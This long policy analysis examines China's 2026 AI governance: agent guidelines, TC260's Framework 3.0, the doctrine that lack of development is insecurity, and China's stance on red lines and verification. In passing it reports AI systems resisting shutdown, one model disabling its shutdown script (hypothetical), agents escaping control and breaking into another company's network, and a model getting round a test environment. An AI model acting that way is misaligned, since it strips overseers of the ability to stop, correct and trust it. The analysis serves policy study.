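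In July 2026 the CAC proposed its own initiative on agents, taking a larger role abroad than Geopolitechs had expected in 2025, when it predicted that the CAC would concentrate on domestic regulation and leave WAICO to represent China. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative* (2026) gives the initiative's full title, which ends with "Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents". Two months earlier, the CAC and two other agencies had issued domestic guidelines that promoted a Chinese protocol for connecting agents and called for an active part in writing international standards. So the CAC is taking an industrial agenda abroad along with a safety agenda.

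Domestic wording also appears in the international texts. Point 7 of the Chair's Statement calls for risk-oriented "agile governance". *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) had already listed "risk-based agile governance" among the principles of Framework 2.0. Point 9 calls for agents to have clearly defined decision-making authority, and the May guidelines had just sorted agents' decisions into three levels. The Chair's Statement probably draws on the domestic documents.

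### Fifty characters in common

The same formula appears in three texts from the summer of 2026. Xi (2026) used it on 17 July in the second proposal of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*. It is also in point 7 of the Chair's Statement (in the English version on the news site Jiemian) and in principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0.

| Part of the passage | Xi's speech, July | Chair's Statement, July | Framework 3.0, September |
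|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Inherent and secondary risks | Security risks | Agents out of control; international consensus |
| Systems to build | Laws, technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | The same four | The same four |
| Added in the middle | Nothing | Risk-oriented, agile and tiered governance | Nothing |
| Next steps | Strengthen the security bottom line; prevent abuse and malicious use | The same | The same |
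| Ending | AI always under human control | The same | The same |

Xi's speech and principle 1.5 contain the same fifty-character passage in Chinese, running from the mention of the four systems to the mention of human control. TC260 evidently copied the passage from the speech.

Part of the formula predates the speech. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response "to ensure that artificial intelligence is safe, reliable, and controllable", as quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). This may be why emergency response appeared in the 2025 Action Plan three months later, although earlier proposals had not mentioned it.

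In Shanghai, Xi ended his advice to all countries with human control, but returned to "safe, reliable, controllable" when he described China's own laws and policies. TC260 then put the human-control wording into a domestic document.

The shared wording is good evidence that the foreign and domestic texts follow one political line, but the three passages are not independent judgements. A foreign diplomat who quotes the formula to a Chinese regulator can expect the regulator to recognise it.

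They also do not establish that the four systems exist. Xi's verb, 推动构建, means to push forward the building of something, a process that can last years. The official English translation of the speech uses "put in place", which sounds closer to completion. None of the three passages sets a deadline or names a responsible agency.

### What foreign audiences hear

Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports. His remark implied that China did not yet have a general AI law for developers to follow.

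The remark matches the State Council's 2026 legislative plan, which China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises. The plan calls for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI and laws about data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, cybersecurity and supply chains. Loss of control might come under cybersecurity or a general AI law, but the summary doesn't list it separately. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks that "small-incision" legislation, meaning narrow laws on particular problems, can deal with typical risks while products are changing so quickly. If the government takes this approach, it could introduce a rule on runaway agents before a general AI law.

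At the UN in September, China's deputy permanent representative, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. This continues China's habit of raising the issue of control over AI in peace and security forums, but the civilian rules for chatbots and agents have little bearing on military AI.

State media make the domestic system sound more official than it is. Lin wrote in the English pages of *Science and Technology Daily* that "the Chinese government has drafted" Framework 2.0 with the help of institutions and companies. The CAC's own announcement calls the same edition a "technical document" of the standards committee. Both descriptions are defensible, since the CAC guided the work, but a foreign reader of Lin's article would expect a government policy with some binding force.

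Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a press release distributed abroad in August 2026, went further in its headline. It opened with the four questions from Xi's speech and described China as "turning principles into deeper, more concrete action".

The emphasis at home can be quite different. On 13 September, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He called for comprehensive improvements in AI security. Chen treated foreign technology as a threat to China, whereas Xi had presented AI risk in Shanghai as a problem for every country. An official can hold both views, but the first is a reason for better defences and domestic suppliers, while the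 second is a reason for limits that would also apply to Chinese developers.

### What has legal force

The instruments below are ordered from law to voluntary guidance. Party documents come last because they have political authority but no legal rank.

| Instrument | Force for a company | Content on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Law | General commitment to risk monitoring and safety supervision |
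| Rules on generative AI services, 2023 | Binding for services to the public | Nothing specific |
| National standard on agent applications | Mandatory once in force; still in drafting | Depends on the final text |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Government policy | "Operational loss of control"; users' final decision |
| TC260's practice guideline on agents, July 2026 | Voluntary | Advice on deploying, running and retiring agents |
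| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | The most detailed treatment |
| Party decisions and Xi's Politburo remarks | Political direction | Supervision, monitoring, warning and emergency response |

**Party documents.** In July 2024 the party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system (人工智能安全监管制度). A regulator cannot fine a company for ignoring that call, but ministries are expected to act on it. The CAC's account of the agent guidelines shows how ministries usually take up party policy. It cites Xi's remarks at the Politburo session and an August 2025 State Council policy as background, then presents the guidelines as a way to carry out that policy.

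In October 2025, Singh reported in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* that China's legislature planned to add AI safety and ethics to the Cybersecurity Law. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, said lawmakers saw the amendment as a "guiding principle". The amended law has been in force since January 2026. Under its article on AI, the state will support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives ministries a legal basis for stricter rules later, but it does not itself oblige developers to keep their models under control.

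The agent guidelines of May 2026 are "implementation opinions", a type of policy document. They are the closest thing to a current government rule on loss of control, but they address it at the level of individual products. They list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. In its account of the guidelines, the Cyberspace Administration of China lists agents' loss of control with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

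The three levels of decision are those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. On a phone, for example, an assistant might leave the signing of a loan to its owner, ask before paying for a taxi, and choose a route by itself. Users also have a right to know what an agent decides and keep the final say, and the agent may not exceed its authorisation. Human control here means the user's personal choice. It would help someone whose assistant tries to spend too much, but a model being tested in a laboratory has no such user.

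English-language reports have made one clause of the guidelines sound stricter than it is. According to The Standard, the rules "require developers" to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the bilingual text published by Sinocism, those four verbs appear in a passage on improving the tools for building agents, in a chapter on foundations for development. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, which is normal in policy documents, so it could equally be addressed to ministries that fund research or to companies. It sets a goal for technology and attaches no penalty.

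English-language headlines differ on whether the document is a set of guidelines or regulations: Xinhua published *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), while City News Service published *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Under the plan City News Service describes, high-risk sectors such as health care would have mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. A recall could be useful against loss of control because it would remove a faulty agent from every customer at once. But these measures depend on further rules for each sector.

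The guidelines also have a commercial purpose. They support the State Council's target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and new smart devices by 2027. Wang Xinrui thinks the guidelines are mainly for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for pilots and wider use.

The most important change under way is a planned mandatory standard called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists it first among 29 mandatory projects and tells the responsible bodies to draft the standards, collect opinions and carry out a technical review. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that rules on agents would take Chinese AI governance beyond content moderation and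 training data. Standard-setters had also published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools.

Most existing AI standards are recommendations. Of the four main standards for generative AI, only the one on labelling content is mandatory, according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Tech Jacks Solutions. TC260's practice guideline on agents, described in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, is a voluntary guide to assessing, running and retiring agents safely.

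### A model that disables its off switch

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a new frontier model and finds that it disables the script meant to shut it down. Framework 3.0 warns of this behaviour, but none of the binding instruments in the table specifically requires the company to run such a test, stop training, or report the result to the CAC. The 2023 rules cover services for the public in China, so they don't apply while the company uses the model only internally.

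If the company wants to offer the model as a chatbot, the CAC must review it first, and the company must label the model's output. The review mainly covers content. A model could answer every politically sensitive question correctly and still resist shutdown when working as an agent. If it broke into another company's network, China's general cybersecurity laws would probably apply, but only after the harm had started.

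The CAC has more power than this list of duties suggests, because Chinese companies rarely defy their regulator, even over something it hasn't yet written down. In 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The state can also use other laws. About two weeks before the agent guidelines came out, the office that screens foreign investment blocked the foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. If officials learned that a Chinese model had escaped its developers, they could very likely stop its release within a day. But they might not learn of it, because the company has no specific duty to tell them.

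A foreign audience could easily overestimate how much of China's domestic safety system is already compulsory. The English version of Xi's speech refers to systems to "put in place", news reports describe "regulations" that "require" things of developers, and Framework 3.0 contains pages of safeguards in official English. Chinese officials have mostly been more careful. Sun spoke of research into legislation, and the CAC called its framework a technical document. Much of the exaggeration comes from translation and journalism.

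The mandatory standard could close part of the gap, depending on what counts as an "agent application" (智能体应用). The term clearly fits a phone assistant or an agent installed by a bank, but it is a weaker fit for a model still being tested by its own developers, as OpenAI's agents were when they escaped in July 2026.

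## Why do Chinese officials say that lack of development is the greatest insecurity?

The sentence 不发展是最大的不安全 ("lack of development is the greatest insecurity") expresses the belief that a backward country cannot protect itself. The Chinese government used it in May 2025 when discussing national security in general. Officials and advisers make much the same argument about AI in different words, which may help explain why China's rules on loss of control are still mostly voluntary. The same argument shaped China's reaction in September 2026, when American AI leaders called for slower AI development.

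### A sentence about the economy

The Chinese government argues that when development and reform stand still, a country struggles to achieve security and weakens the foundations of the security it has. The statement that lack of development is the greatest insecurity appears in the State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"), published on 12 May 2025. It comes straight after the statement that high-quality development is the "first priority" (第一要务).

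Xi made this argument before the white paper. In May 2014, he told a summit on Asian security in Shanghai that for most Asian countries development was the greatest security and the "master key" (总钥匙) to the region's security problems. In *习近平安全观及其时代价值*, Sun Yeqing, a professor at Shanghai's party school, treats the master key as the main innovation in Xi's thinking on security. Zhang Jun, the ambassador who compared AI to a runaway horse, similarly urged governments at a UN meeting on conflict to find the key to the global security crisis in development, according to Xinhua's *Development holds key to unraveling global security crisis*.

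Inside China, however, party doctrine had been moving away from treating development as sufficient. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, reform-era officials worked under slogans such as "development is the solution to all of our problems". In early 2022 the party sent its committees a 150-page manual on national security that warned that development was "not everything". Officials now had to use development to advance security and security to protect development. The party's Central Committee had already put "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) into its guidance for the next five-year plan in October 2020, according to Jie Dalei of Peking University in *理论视野下的安全与发展*.

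Against this background, the 2025 sentence reads partly as a warning not to overdo security. Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made that warning openly about the economy. In Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*, he argues that China must not sacrifice development for security, because development is the greatest security for a large developing country.

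The white paper pairs its statement that lack of development is the greatest insecurity with the reverse claim. Its next paragraph begins by saying that without high-level security there is no high-quality development, so quoting only the first statement leaves out half of the argument.

### The argument in steps

Neither the manual nor the white paper sets the argument out formally, but together they supply its parts:

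1. A backward country is exposed to pressure. The manual warns of "strangleholds" (卡脖子), points in a supply chain where a foreign power can cut Chinese companies off from technology they need. The white paper admits that others still control some of China's key technologies, and it lists high-end chips among those China must master.
2. The means of protection come from capable industries. The government wants to seek security by steadily enlarging the country's "material and technological base".
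3. Slowing down can therefore be unsafe in itself, because it prolongs the exposure and delays the protection.

Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software automatically, shows how the argument applies to AI. A country without such a model would find the flaws in its power grid's software more slowly than an attacker who had one. The release of Mythos alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint (2026). The Chinese developer Z.AI said in August that it had done so.

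不发展 means "not developing", and the white paper's explanation concerns an economy that stands still, so it doesn't follow that every slowdown makes a country less safe. In the same passage, the government says it wants to keep the speed of development in line with what society can bear (社会可承受的程度). A Chinese official who wanted to delay a dangerous model could cite that line.

### Who applies it to AI?

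Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, made a milder version of this argument in November 2025 at a forum on frontier models in Wuzhen. According to *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025), he said China would continue to prioritise AI development in its plan for 2026 to 2030. This is a clear statement of priorities from the main regulator of AI services, but it isn't a claim that slower development would be dangerous.

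The closest match to this claim comes from Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. In December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that fears alone were no reason to restrict it. He made an exception for AI systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design. The source is sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian version of a South China Morning Post report, so his exact wording is uncertain.

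That exception may be broader than Gao intended. The models that TC260 describes as resisting shutdown arguably already exceed the limits of their design, so a regulator who followed Gao's advice strictly might have to restrict some existing systems.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reports that he also called AI an engineering system built by people, not a force of nature, and advised letting evidence and the market set the pace of its development. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support an unrestricted pace, because aviation authorities keep a new aircraft on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, however much the delay costs.

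Other Chinese experts disagree with this approach. Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who helped draft the declaration with France, argued in February 2026 that safety should be the top priority in any work on superintelligence. His interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), has "Better slow than sorry" in its headline. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own, but the interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, so the subject was evidently not taboo. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, went further in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), proposing that AI safety be designed around the worst case, an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident.

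### Which comes first?

The official formula for AI is 发展与安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". The white paper applies it to AI supervision, and TC260 repeated it in Framework 3.0. Yet TC260 also called the innovative development of AI the "first priority" there. The white paper is no tidier:

| What it ranks | Wording | Text |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality development | "First priority" (第一要务) | White paper |
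| National security | "Matter of first importance" (头等大事) | White paper |
| Political security | "In first place" (摆在首位) | White paper |
| Development and security in AI | "Equal emphasis" (并重) | White paper, Framework 3.0 |
| Innovative development of AI | "First priority" | Framework 3.0 |

Because so many things are ranked first, the wording alone doesn't show which takes priority when they conflict. Political security is the most likely candidate, since the white paper calls it the lifeline (生命线) of national security and defines it mainly as the party's hold on power.

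The formulas are compatible if development is the aim and security limits how China pursues it. The white paper supports this reading, because it calls for clear security boundaries and a "bottom line" that must hold. China has enforced such a limit before, when companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023, but the rules behind that delay mainly concerned content. The formula doesn't specify how much evidence that a model was escaping human control would justify a similar delay.

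In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati describes security and development as both reinforcing each other and competing in China's AI debate. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how Chinese leaders see their country's technological and economic position. If this is right, "equal emphasis" covers a range of policies, and China will lean towards growth when its leaders think it is behind.

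### Four days in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most powerful models because their capabilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. He called for tighter limits on chip sales to China and for measures against companies that train their models on the output of American models.

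Chinese state media concentrated on the second half of the proposal. On Sunday, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and on Monday China Daily described the American executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. Global Times also used the danger as an argument for including China, saying that excluding it would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

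Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke on Monday of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint reports that he was replying to calls for a slowdown. He probably was, but he doesn't mention speed in the sentence CNA quotes, and he could have been objecting to the warnings of extinction, the chip controls or both. Beijing worries that Washington will use AI safety to justify new restrictions on Chinese developers, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Vedomosti.

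On Tuesday Guo said that the speed of AI's development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent AI from "getting out of control". He was restating the existing line, not changing his mind from the day before. His sentence closely follows the one in Xi's July speech about improving measures against loss of control faster as the technology advances. In the same statement, as PTI reports it, Guo also repeated Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" and the formula of equal emphasis.

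Guo's two statements are consistent, since in both he supported cooperation on governance without accepting a slower pace. He also said on Tuesday that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, which was both a general principle and a reply to Amodei.

The Chinese newspapers' accusation that the Americans wanted a slowdown to preserve their dominance has some support in Amodei's text, since he asked for both a slowdown and a lasting lead. Mint also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a wish for dominance doesn't fully explain the proposal, because the leading companies were the ones that would have to slow down. President Trump wanted an American lead, yet he called the campaign against AI a "sick conspiracy" and claimed that only China was happy about it.

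### Chen Yixin and Eric Xu

Two other Chinese statements that week show how the doctrine is applied. Amar Ujala's *'डर ना फैलाएं'* (2026) reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on Sunday in the magazine China Cyberspace. Besides warning about American models, he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He said AI threatened party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it, and he asked for more party control over it.

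Chen's April essay in the party journal Qiushi, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), treats the coordination of development and security as a major principle of party rule. His September article applies this principle to foreign hackers and spies. Better technology does protect a country against them, so a security minister has little reason to see a conflict between safety and speed. The conflict is much sharper for the risk of models escaping their developers' control, which press accounts of the article don't mention.

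Eric Xu of Huawei was speaking at the company's conference in Shanghai that week when he said Chinese developers needed to speed up. According to Reuters, as quoted in The Korea Times, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, but he also accepted the need for balance. NOWnews's *放緩AI恐慌？華為狂打臉* (2026) turned this into a headline that Chinese AI was not yet "qualified" to fear loss of control, which is considerably stronger than the words Reuters quoted.

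Xu said that American companies noticed the risks because only they knew how far their technology had come. This is partly reasonable, since outsiders can't easily study a model they have no access to. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees in Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are nearer the frontier. But she adds that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. Chinese laboratories may therefore miss some risks because they haven't looked for them, not only because their models are weaker.

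The evidence already conflicted with the first explanation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had got round a test environment, and a recent paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times. Chinese developers were encountering these problems without speeding up.

Xu also has a commercial interest in speed. Huawei makes AI chips and can't yet produce enough computing equipment to meet Chinese demand. But he named the safety and privacy of agents as one of Huawei's priorities. He expects as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035, so even small failure rates would matter a great deal.

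### When the harm is shared

The argument that lack of development is unsafe works best when the danger comes from someone else. If a foreign government can cut off chips or hack into a bank, a stronger domestic industry reduces the harm. The argument also applies, up to a point, to research on controlling AI, because engineers learn more about dangerous behaviour from capable models than from weak ones.

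Loss of control is different because the country that built an AI system has no special protection if the system escapes and copies itself across the world's networks. Each additional laboratory at the frontier is also another place where an escape could begin. The white paper makes a similar point about climate change and cybersecurity, saying that no country can stay safe from them alone.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the doctrine can and can't justify. Suppose that each of two countries, China and the United States, adds 5 points of expected damage from loss of control if it develops AI at full speed, and that the damage falls on both equally. A country that slows down alone loses another 8 points because its rival can put pressure on it. China's expected losses are then:

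| | United States slows down | United States continues |
|---|---|---|
| China slows down | 0 | 13 |
| China continues | 5 | 10 |

If the United States continues, China does better by continuing too (10 instead of 13), and this is where the doctrine is strongest. If the United States slows down, China does better by slowing down as well (0 instead of 5). So the fear of falling behind is a reason not to slow down alone, but not a reason to refuse to slow down together.

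The result depends on the numbers. If China lost fewer than 5 points by falling behind, it should slow down even if the Americans did not. If it valued being ahead at more than 5 points, it would continue even after the Americans slowed down, but it could no longer say that it was only protecting itself, because it would be pursuing an advantage.

Amodei's proposal doesn't fit the top left box, because he wanted to keep the chip controls and the American lead. If China slowed down on those terms, it would still face the 8 points of pressure, compared with 5 if it continued. China's refusal was therefore predictable, and is poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer on equal terms.

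American officials reason the same way. On 8 September, four days before Amodei's call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, responded that the two governments should jointly define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige them to slow down. The Chinese doctrine set out in the white paper would allow a joint slowdown, since neither country would be left behind. But a joint definition would be hard to write, and each government would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

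Meanwhile, Chinese companies are moving towards the systems that worry Amodei. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself, Mint reports. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions, which engineers still understand poorly. This follows the doctrine's approach to shared harm, in which the industry that creates the danger also pays for the remedy. That approach works only if the remedy is ready before the dangerous systems are, but Tang plans to start work on both at the same time.

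## Would China accept red lines or outside checks on frontier developers?

China has in effect accepted one red line by agreeing with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of its main texts sets a comparable limit on what a frontier model may do. In those texts, Chinese officials call for countries to share information about threats and prepare together for emergencies, but they neither propose nor reject foreign inspection of AI developers. Some Chinese scientists have gone much further and signed calls for an international body to verify that no developer crosses agreed lines.

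### Li Qiang in Davos

Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024 that AI development needed "a red line that must not be crossed", according to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. Caixin Global's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reports that he also said humans must control machines, not the other way round. The two remarks came close together, so he probably had some kind of loss of control in mind. He didn't specify what an AI system would have to do to cross the line.

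The setting also makes the remark weaker evidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* reports that Li made it after his speech, in a long answer to a question about China's role in global AI governance, and that he announced no new policy. In the same answer, he asked for AI to benefit most of humanity and gave priority to developing countries.

A year later in Davos, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition" between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He also offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN, according to MIRI's collection of Chinese statements. Ding was firmer than Li about wanting rules, but he was just as vague about what they would contain.

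Li raised human control again in July 2025, in his opening remarks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The conference published the 2025 Action Plan the same day. The plan lacks the human-control clause, but the leadership had evidently not abandoned the idea when the drafters left it out. The government never published the full speech, and the official summary doesn't show whether Li mentioned a red line again.

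### Five lines from Beijing

The most precise red lines with Chinese signatures come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five:

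- **Copying and self-improvement.** People must explicitly approve and assist whenever an AI system copies itself or makes itself more capable. This includes building new systems as capable as itself.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
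- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross, or is likely to cross, the other lines.

Several of these red lines forbid models from having a dangerous capability, even if they never use it. For example, a model that could attack a bank by itself would cross the line on cyberattacks even if it never attacked one. On a strict reading, OpenAI has probably crossed that line already, because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

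The scientists also described how governments could enforce the lines. Each government would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and its regulators would adopt requirements aligned with global standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met the global standards, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Auditing a country's regulations is less intrusive than sending foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

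The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is the organisers' account of a private meeting, and it doesn't name the officials.

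In Venice that September, the group proposed that national AI safety authorities meet, agree on contingency plans for emergencies and commit to registering models, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Over time, a joint body of these authorities could verify how each country applied the rules, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

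Tang Jie signed the Venice statement as Zhipu's chief scientist. Less than two years later, he told employees that the company, now called Z.AI, would work on AI that can improve itself. This work would not cross the red line on self-improvement if people approved and assisted with each step, but outsiders could not know whether they had.

At the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Their signatures are the closest to official ones on any of these statements, but they don't commit the ministry.

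The meeting ended the day before the conference published the 2025 Action Plan, so the lack of red lines in the plan proves little. The 2026 Chair's Statement came a year later, which left time to consider red lines, but it does not include them either.

### Who from China backed the Global Call?

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, a wider group published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the appeal in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) and quoted its warning of "unprecedented dangers", so the subject was acceptable in official media.

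Yao signed, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua professors Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang. The Chinese organisations on the list include Z.AI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. In *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the campaign's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, do not endorse any specific red line. Their examples include bans on self-copying and on help with weapons of mass destruction, and a "termination principle" against building AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

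Some of these signatories are close to the state. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Huo Fupeng, an official at the state economic planner, said in July 2025 that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI. That month, the association presented voluntary safety commitments from 22 companies. But the text did not define the frontier risks that the companies promised to prevent, so the scientists' access to officials had not yet produced even a voluntary red line.

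CeSIA and The Future Society count Li Qiang among the political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is generous because his Davos remark did not mention a treaty. Their list of places represented at their workshops includes Brazil, India, Japan and the EU, but not China. However, they say they have been in touch with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and they do not name them all.

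Beijing may still find a reason to respond. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina that China's leaders have a growing incentive to show people such as the signatories that Beijing shares their concerns, because Chinese models are catching up and need foreign markets.

### From a listed risk to a forbidden one

The table compares the proposed lines with the nearest Chinese official text.

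| Proposed line | Nearest official text | Is it a prohibition? |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides to use nuclear weapons | Understanding with the United States, 2024 | Yes, as a political commitment |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Working paper, 2022 | Suggested, for a very narrow class |
| Copying and self-improvement | Frameworks 1.0 and 3.0 | No, described as risks |
| Power seeking | Framework 1.0 | No, described as a risk |
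| Help with weapons of mass destruction | All three Frameworks | No, developers receive advice |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Framework 3.0 | No, described as a risk |
| Deceiving evaluators | Framework 3.0 | No, described as a risk |
| AI that people cannot shut down | Zhang Jun's speech, 2023; Framework 2.0 | No, a way to stop AI is recommended |

The prohibitions all concern military uses. Dangerous behaviours of frontier models appear only as risks, which a regulator may weigh against a model's benefits. A red line would forbid those behaviours whatever the benefits. If China does adopt one, it could develop from TC260's call to study agreed norms on catastrophic risk.

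The Shanghai AI Laboratory has shown how such a norm might work. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, that covers self-copying, deception, uncontrolled AI research and other dangers. Each danger has an early-warning indicator before the red line, so a developer can add safeguards before crossing it. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 leading models against these thresholds. The framework is only guidance, but a government could use it as a starting point for a testable red line.

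### Equal rights, consensus and the UN

Chinese officials attach conditions to any international rule. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu gave the clearest recent list at the UN in September 2025 (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He began with sovereign equality, meaning every country has a right to develop AI and an equal part in decisions about it. He said that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" and that the UN should be the main channel.

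The right to develop AI goes back to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2023 Initiative, which also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries. Under this principle, China would have to reject a rule that let only the current leaders train the largest models. China could accept a rule that stopped every developer at the same point, although that would still leave the leaders ahead.

The 2023 Initiative uses sovereignty in a narrow sense, in a proposal about AI products that cross borders. Foreign suppliers must obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. That would apply to an American chatbot in China, but it doesn't settle whether inspectors may visit a Chinese laboratory.

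The Initiative also calls for "consensus-based decision-making" and respect for differences between countries' policies. Consensus would keep China from being outvoted on a red line, but it would also let the United States or any other participant block one. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi called for a consensus-based framework "at an early date". He may have to choose between speed and consensus, since so many governments could block an agreement.

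Ma and Xi both opposed "overstretching" national security, a complaint aimed mainly at American chip controls. But any limit on a model that helps design weapons is also a security measure, so a government that disliked such a safety rule could call it overstretching too.

None of these principles rules out inspection under a treaty that China has joined voluntarily. China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have the right to visit declared sites in member states, so Beijing can reconcile foreign inspections with sovereignty. Inspecting AI would be harder, because anyone who copied a model's parameters during a visit would leave with the product itself.

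### Six checks

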